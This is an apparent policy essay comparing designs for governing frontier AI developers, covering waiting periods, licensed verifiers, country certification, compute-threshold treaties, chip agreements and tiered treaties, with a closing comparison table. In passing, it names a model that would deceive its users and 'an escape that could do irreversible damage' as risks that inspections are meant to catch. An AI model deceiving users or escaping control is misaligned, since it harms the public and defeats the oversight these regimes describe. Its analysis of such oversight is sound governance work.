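Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, according to *Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. If each model helped to build its successor and building took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. Because building a model takes much longer than two weeks, the trial probably slows Anthropic very little.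 None of these periods limits how large each improvement can be. Because the rule covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company might avoid it by training a series of slightly better ones.

A federal law of this kind would still let duties differ from state to state. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei's view that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave the states free to go further. The stricter duties would then depend on where a company does business rather than on a level it had chosen. Amodei also thinks that obeying the law should not by itself protect a company from lawsuits. A regime that followed this view could not promise companies immunity in return for accepting more evaluators.

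thezvi supports most of the principles but doubts that they would bite. He doesn't see how a law could specify a risk report that a determined company could not write around. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another for its own use. The objection applies to any core duty that consists of writing something down, including C's published policy.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed more specific duties in June 2026. Frontier developers would publish test results, safety frameworks and regular risk reports. According to The Decoder, the risk reports would be due at least every six months and reports of serious security incidents within 15 days. Each developer would also have six months to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. Deadlines like these make a duty much easier to check, although an outsider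 still has to judge the quality of the reports.

Australia may be the first to legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the government's plan, announced on 10 November, to impose duties on every frontier company that wants to operate there. The companies would have to secure their models, admit independent evaluators and report incidents quickly, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties. This plan has no levels either. The government has not yet decided which models would count as frontier, so a developer in C's position can't tell whether it would be covered.

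### Licensed private verifiers

The proposed FRONTIER Act in the United States would provide for independent verification organisations, private bodies that a public authority approves to check developers. The idea draws heavily on Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for "regulatory markets" for AI. In their version, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving those results. Each developer must buy the services of one of these regulators.

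Under this model, the core is whatever result the government requires, and there are no levels. Levels could be added by licensing different verifiers for different work, so that B hired one to test finished models and A hired one to work inside the company. This is again an inference. The greater worry is that a developer that dislikes a finding can switch verifiers. If one verifier passes 90% of the models it examines and another passes 60%, C will hire the first, and the second may have to relax its tests to stay in business.

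According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June framework would create a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that no developer could pick the most lenient one.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that assigning auditors to companies can make their reports much more accurate. Factories there had to hire private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves, to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 plants over two years. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

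The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of random assignment. Repeating a measurement of smoke is also easier than repeating a judgement about whether a model would deceive its users. And with only a handful of qualified AI evaluators, there are few to choose from at random. Still, an AI regime could adopt every part of the treatment: members could pay into a common fund, an independent body could choose the evaluators, and a second team could repeat part of their work.

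### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries. Each government would regulate the developers on its own territory, and the organisation would check whether the government's rules and enforcement met an international standard. It would not inspect developers, so companies would have less reason to fear for their trade secrets.

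Certified countries would refuse to import AI-dependent products from countries without a certificate. They could also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries. The organisation could make both measures a condition of the certificate, which would keep a certified country from profiting by trading with countries the others had shut out.

The proposal resembles the oversight of aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits how governments supervise their airlines, but it relies on governments to act on poor results. The United States also assesses other countries' aviation authorities against these standards. In May 2021 it found that Mexico's authority did not meet them, and Mexican airlines could not open new routes to the United States until September 2023. The restriction evidently mattered to Mexico, which changed its laws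 to recover its rating. But it applied to every Mexican airline, regardless of how well the airline maintained its planes.

Trager's design centers on an international standard. A country either has a certificate or doesn't, so the design has no levels, and a developer's duties depend on its government. A country could demand more than the standard. Drafters could also create a higher certificate for countries that require embedded evaluators, and give those countries easier access to chips. The higher certificate is an inference, and it would need great care, because countries with only the basic certificate might see it as a way to keep them behind.

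### A compute threshold and a chip agreement

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten (2025) reviewed earlier proposals for international agreements and made their own in *Recommendations for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. Developers would need rigorous oversight to train any model using more than a certain amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and governance, and development could continue only while they were satisfied. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

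The treaty sets a single threshold and has no levels of participation. A, B and C would each take on the same duties as soon as they trained a large enough model. Today's AI safety institutes would need far greater powers. The British institute, for example, tests models by agreement with the companies.

The threshold would also need regular changes. Suppose it is 10^26 operations and developers halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year. After three years, C could train an equally capable model with an eighth as many operations (1.25 × 10^25), and the treaty would no longer cover that model. Scholefield and colleagues therefore want a flexible structure that can be updated in response to new research. A capability threshold would be harder to measure in a regime with A, B and C, but it would also be harder for them to avoid.

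In a paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI, Haydn Belfield (2025) pairs an inspection agency with a trade agreement. The International AI Agency would monitor national regulation and certify countries whose rules for frontier AI were adequate. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, countries without this certification could not import advanced chips. Belfield compares the agency to the IAEA and the agreement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

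This gives the regime a benefit that matters to almost every developer and that a few governments can withhold, because very few companies make the most advanced chips. If C's country lost its certificate, the effect would be gradual, since C would keep its existing chips and fall behind only as they aged. The agreement would be weakest against a country that could build a complete chip supply chain, because that country would have less to lose.

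Belfield's design also has no levels. A country could receive more chips for accepting closer inspection, but that too is an inference. This would reward A's country for the scrutiny A accepts. It would also leave the most closely inspected developers with the most capable systems, which is good only if the inspections work.

### A "level zero" core with optional protocols

One proposed treaty organisation would have levels. All members would accept a common core, called "level zero", and each would decide which optional protocols to add. States could agree quickly on the core, and those that wanted stricter rules could adopt them without waiting for the rest. The European Space Agency has nearly the same arrangement, with mandatory activities and optional programmes.

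How well this design works depends heavily on which duties the drafters leave for the protocols. For example, about 175 states have joined the UN Convention against Torture and promised not to torture anyone, but only a little over half of them have accepted the optional protocol that lets international inspectors visit prisons and police cells. For the others, the UN committee that monitors the convention relies mostly on the governments' own reports and on complaints from outside. A state also has less reason to accept the protocol if it has more to hide. If level zero required every country to control its frontier developers but left inspection to a protocol, C's country could promise to control its developers and still refuse inspection.

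The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, applies in full to public authorities but lets each government choose whether to apply the same obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The United States signed on the first day, but the convention specifies little about what American developers must do. Since almost all frontier developers are private, drafters who want A, B and C in the core have to settle the duties of private companies there.

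Three rules would make optional protocols safer. Level zero should include a minimum inspection. Only participants in a protocol should vote on its details, so that C's country can't weaken the rules for A. A country whose developers reach the frontier should have to join the relevant protocol by a fixed date. These rules are inferences from the earlier cases, especially the European ones, and are not part of the proposal.

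### Shared values or open membership

Treaties also have to settle which countries may join. Amodei's second step includes only democracies, and authoritarian governments join at the third. The Global Partnership on AI, which fifteen members founded in 2020, similarly requires members to support principles that include human rights and democratic values. In July 2025, by contrast, China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. The Chinese government presented it as open to all countries and particularly useful to developing ones.

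Members with similar values can agree on more, trust each other's inspectors more readily, and share information they would not give a rival. This is the argument for starting with a small, committed group, which Downs and colleagues would expect to produce deeper rules. But a group of democracies that leaves out China also leaves out DeepSeek and Alibaba, and so may not cover the developer most likely to allow theft of model weights or an escape that could do irreversible damage.

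Open membership brings in more of the developers that matter, but each new member also votes according to its own preferences. If members decide by consensus, a government that wants no inspections can block them for everyone. The size of the membership may also be a poor measure of safety. An organisation with 100 members, none of which has a frontier developer on its territory, has less influence over catastrophic risk than one with only China and the United States.

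Shared values are also a poor substitute for inspection. Meta and Anthropic are based in the same democracy, yet Meta refused the whole EU code and Anthropic signed all of it. A better test for joining the core is whether a government lets inspectors verify that its developers comply. China could join by allowing inspections, while a democracy that refused them could not. Shared values could still govern admission to higher levels, where members exchange details about attacks or the inner workings of models. Two organisations, one for each group, would be worse than one with levels unless they at least used the same core and recognised each other's inspections.

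### When C refuses a new core rule

Suppose a regime includes A, B and C. After an incident, A and B want a new core rule, but C refuses to accept it. The rule would require each developer to list all its capable models, including internal ones, and let an evaluator check the list.

In the first design, all three belong to a voluntary standards authority, there is no public regulator, and a majority can change the core. The vote goes against C, which then weighs the value of membership against the burden of its duties. If membership is worth 5 to C and its present duties are a burden of 2, C will accept a new rule that adds 2, because it still comes out 1 ahead. If the rule adds 4, C does better to leave. The authority can expel C or accept its resignation, but it cannot inspect C afterwards.

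A and B then have three awkward choices. They can let C go and know less about its models than before. They can exempt C, but then the rule is no longer core, and B may ask for an exemption next. Or they can make the rule cheaper for C, for example by paying for the evaluator. In this example C is only 1 short, so a small subsidy would keep it in. Money will not help if C is hiding a model, because complying would then hurt C far more than paying an evaluator's fee.

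In the second design, an international organisation certifies countries. A and C are in the same country, and B is in another. The organisation adopts the rule as part of its standard, and C's government has to put it into law. If the government passes and enforces the law, C's refusal is an ordinary breach of it, and C must comply, stop training frontier models or move abroad. Moving would help C only if it could still get chips and sell its products from an uncertified country.

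But the government may take C's side, perhaps because C builds systems for its army. The organisation can then withdraw the country's certificate, and other countries stop selling it chips. This also punishes A, which has done everything asked of it. A now has a strong reason to lobby its government against C, and this lobbying may be the quickest way to change the government's mind. A also has a reason to move to B's country, and B gains customers at A's expense.

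The other countries may hesitate as well. Refusing to trade with a small country costs them little, but they might prefer to find an excuse to keep trading with a large one that buys many of their exports.

The voluntary authority therefore fails if C doesn't value its membership enough. Certification fails if C's government values C too much to punish it. Certification is still stronger, because most developers could do without a label more easily than they could replace their chips or their home market, but it takes far longer to set up. A national law falls between the two. If the country where A and C are based made the listing rule a condition of training frontier models, it could punish C and leave A alone.

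### The critics of self-regulation and the companies' reply

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself. He notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company, Anthropic, was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown benefits whichever company is ahead, so Karpf's objection does not depend on Amodei being insincere.

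Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote on his blog that everyone agrees guardrails are needed, and that the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere has signed the whole EU code, so his objection is hard to dismiss as a refusal to accept any rules. However, Cohere would benefit from rules that cost its larger competitors more.

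李 reports a similar worry that the Standards Authority could become a barrier for developers of open models, who would have no part in writing the standards. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group with some of the same founders, doubted that another such body would solve much and suggested that companies and politicians sometimes create institutions to answer public concern.

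Voluntary promises are also hard to check. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company knew the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to begin. The blogger accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic's October prospectus listed it as a risk for investors and a false statement there could have legal consequences. He raises the same objection to the 14-day wait, which exempts safety research and lets Anthropic decide what qualifies. METR's team inside Anthropic could check both promises if it had a mandate to do so and could publish its findings.

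The plainest of the companies' several answers is that Amodei does not claim that self-regulation is enough. Stanton quotes him as writing that nobody should trust it "as a complete solution", because a single company's defection could put the public at risk. This weakest-link argument leads him to ask for a law that binds everyone.

Another answer is that voluntary steps spread. Amodei calls this a race to the top. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the race. The spread of embedded evaluators from Anthropic to OpenAI supports his view, but OpenAI granted much narrower access, which suggests that rivals may copy the name of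 a practice more readily than its substance.

OpenAI argues for shared standards because a careful company should not lose out to careless ones. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for compatible national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reports, and for the United States to lead. Neither company can pass a law, and the White House told them to reach a consensus first. According to Asianet Newsable, some of their representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later.

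That is a fair reason for not waiting, but it doesn't answer Gomez's objection, because founders who have to act before the government does can still share control. FINRA's board, for example, has more public members than industry ones. The Standards Authority could do the same, publish its conditions for admission, and apply each rule to its founders first. Its founding documents could also commit it to submit to a public regulator as soon as one exists. If the founders refused terms like these, the critics' case would be much stronger.

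### The designs compared

The table applies the same questions to each design. An asterisk marks an inference.

| Design | Core | Levels | Benefit of membership | Who sets the rules | Who checks | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided, probably testing and incident reports* | None | Undecided, perhaps a certificate* | Undecided | Qualified auditors, perhaps the authority itself | Free to leave* |
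| FINRA | Rules for brokers | A shorter rulebook for limited business | Permission to deal with the public | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA, under the SEC | Approval before expanding, and liability for two years after leaving |
| Amodei's five principles | All five | None | Permission to operate | Congress, and states that go further | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Only by giving up frontier models* |
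| Independent verification organisations | Results that the government requires | None | Permission to operate, or a legal advantage* | Government sets results, and verifiers choose methods | Licensed private bodies | Between verifiers, unless someone assigns them* |
| Certification of countries | International standard for national rules | None | Trade in AI products and chips | Member states* | International body checks governments, which check developers | A country gains or loses its certificate |
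| Conditional AI safety treaty | Audits above a compute threshold | None | Permission to continue training | Member states* | Auditors under a network of safety institutes | Duties begin at the threshold |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Adequate national regulation | None | Access to advanced chips | Member states* | International AI Agency | A country gains or loses its certificate |
| Treaty with "level zero" | Level zero | Optional protocols | Depends on the protocol* | All members for the core, participants for each protocol* | Inspectors with a minimum role in the core* | States add protocols |
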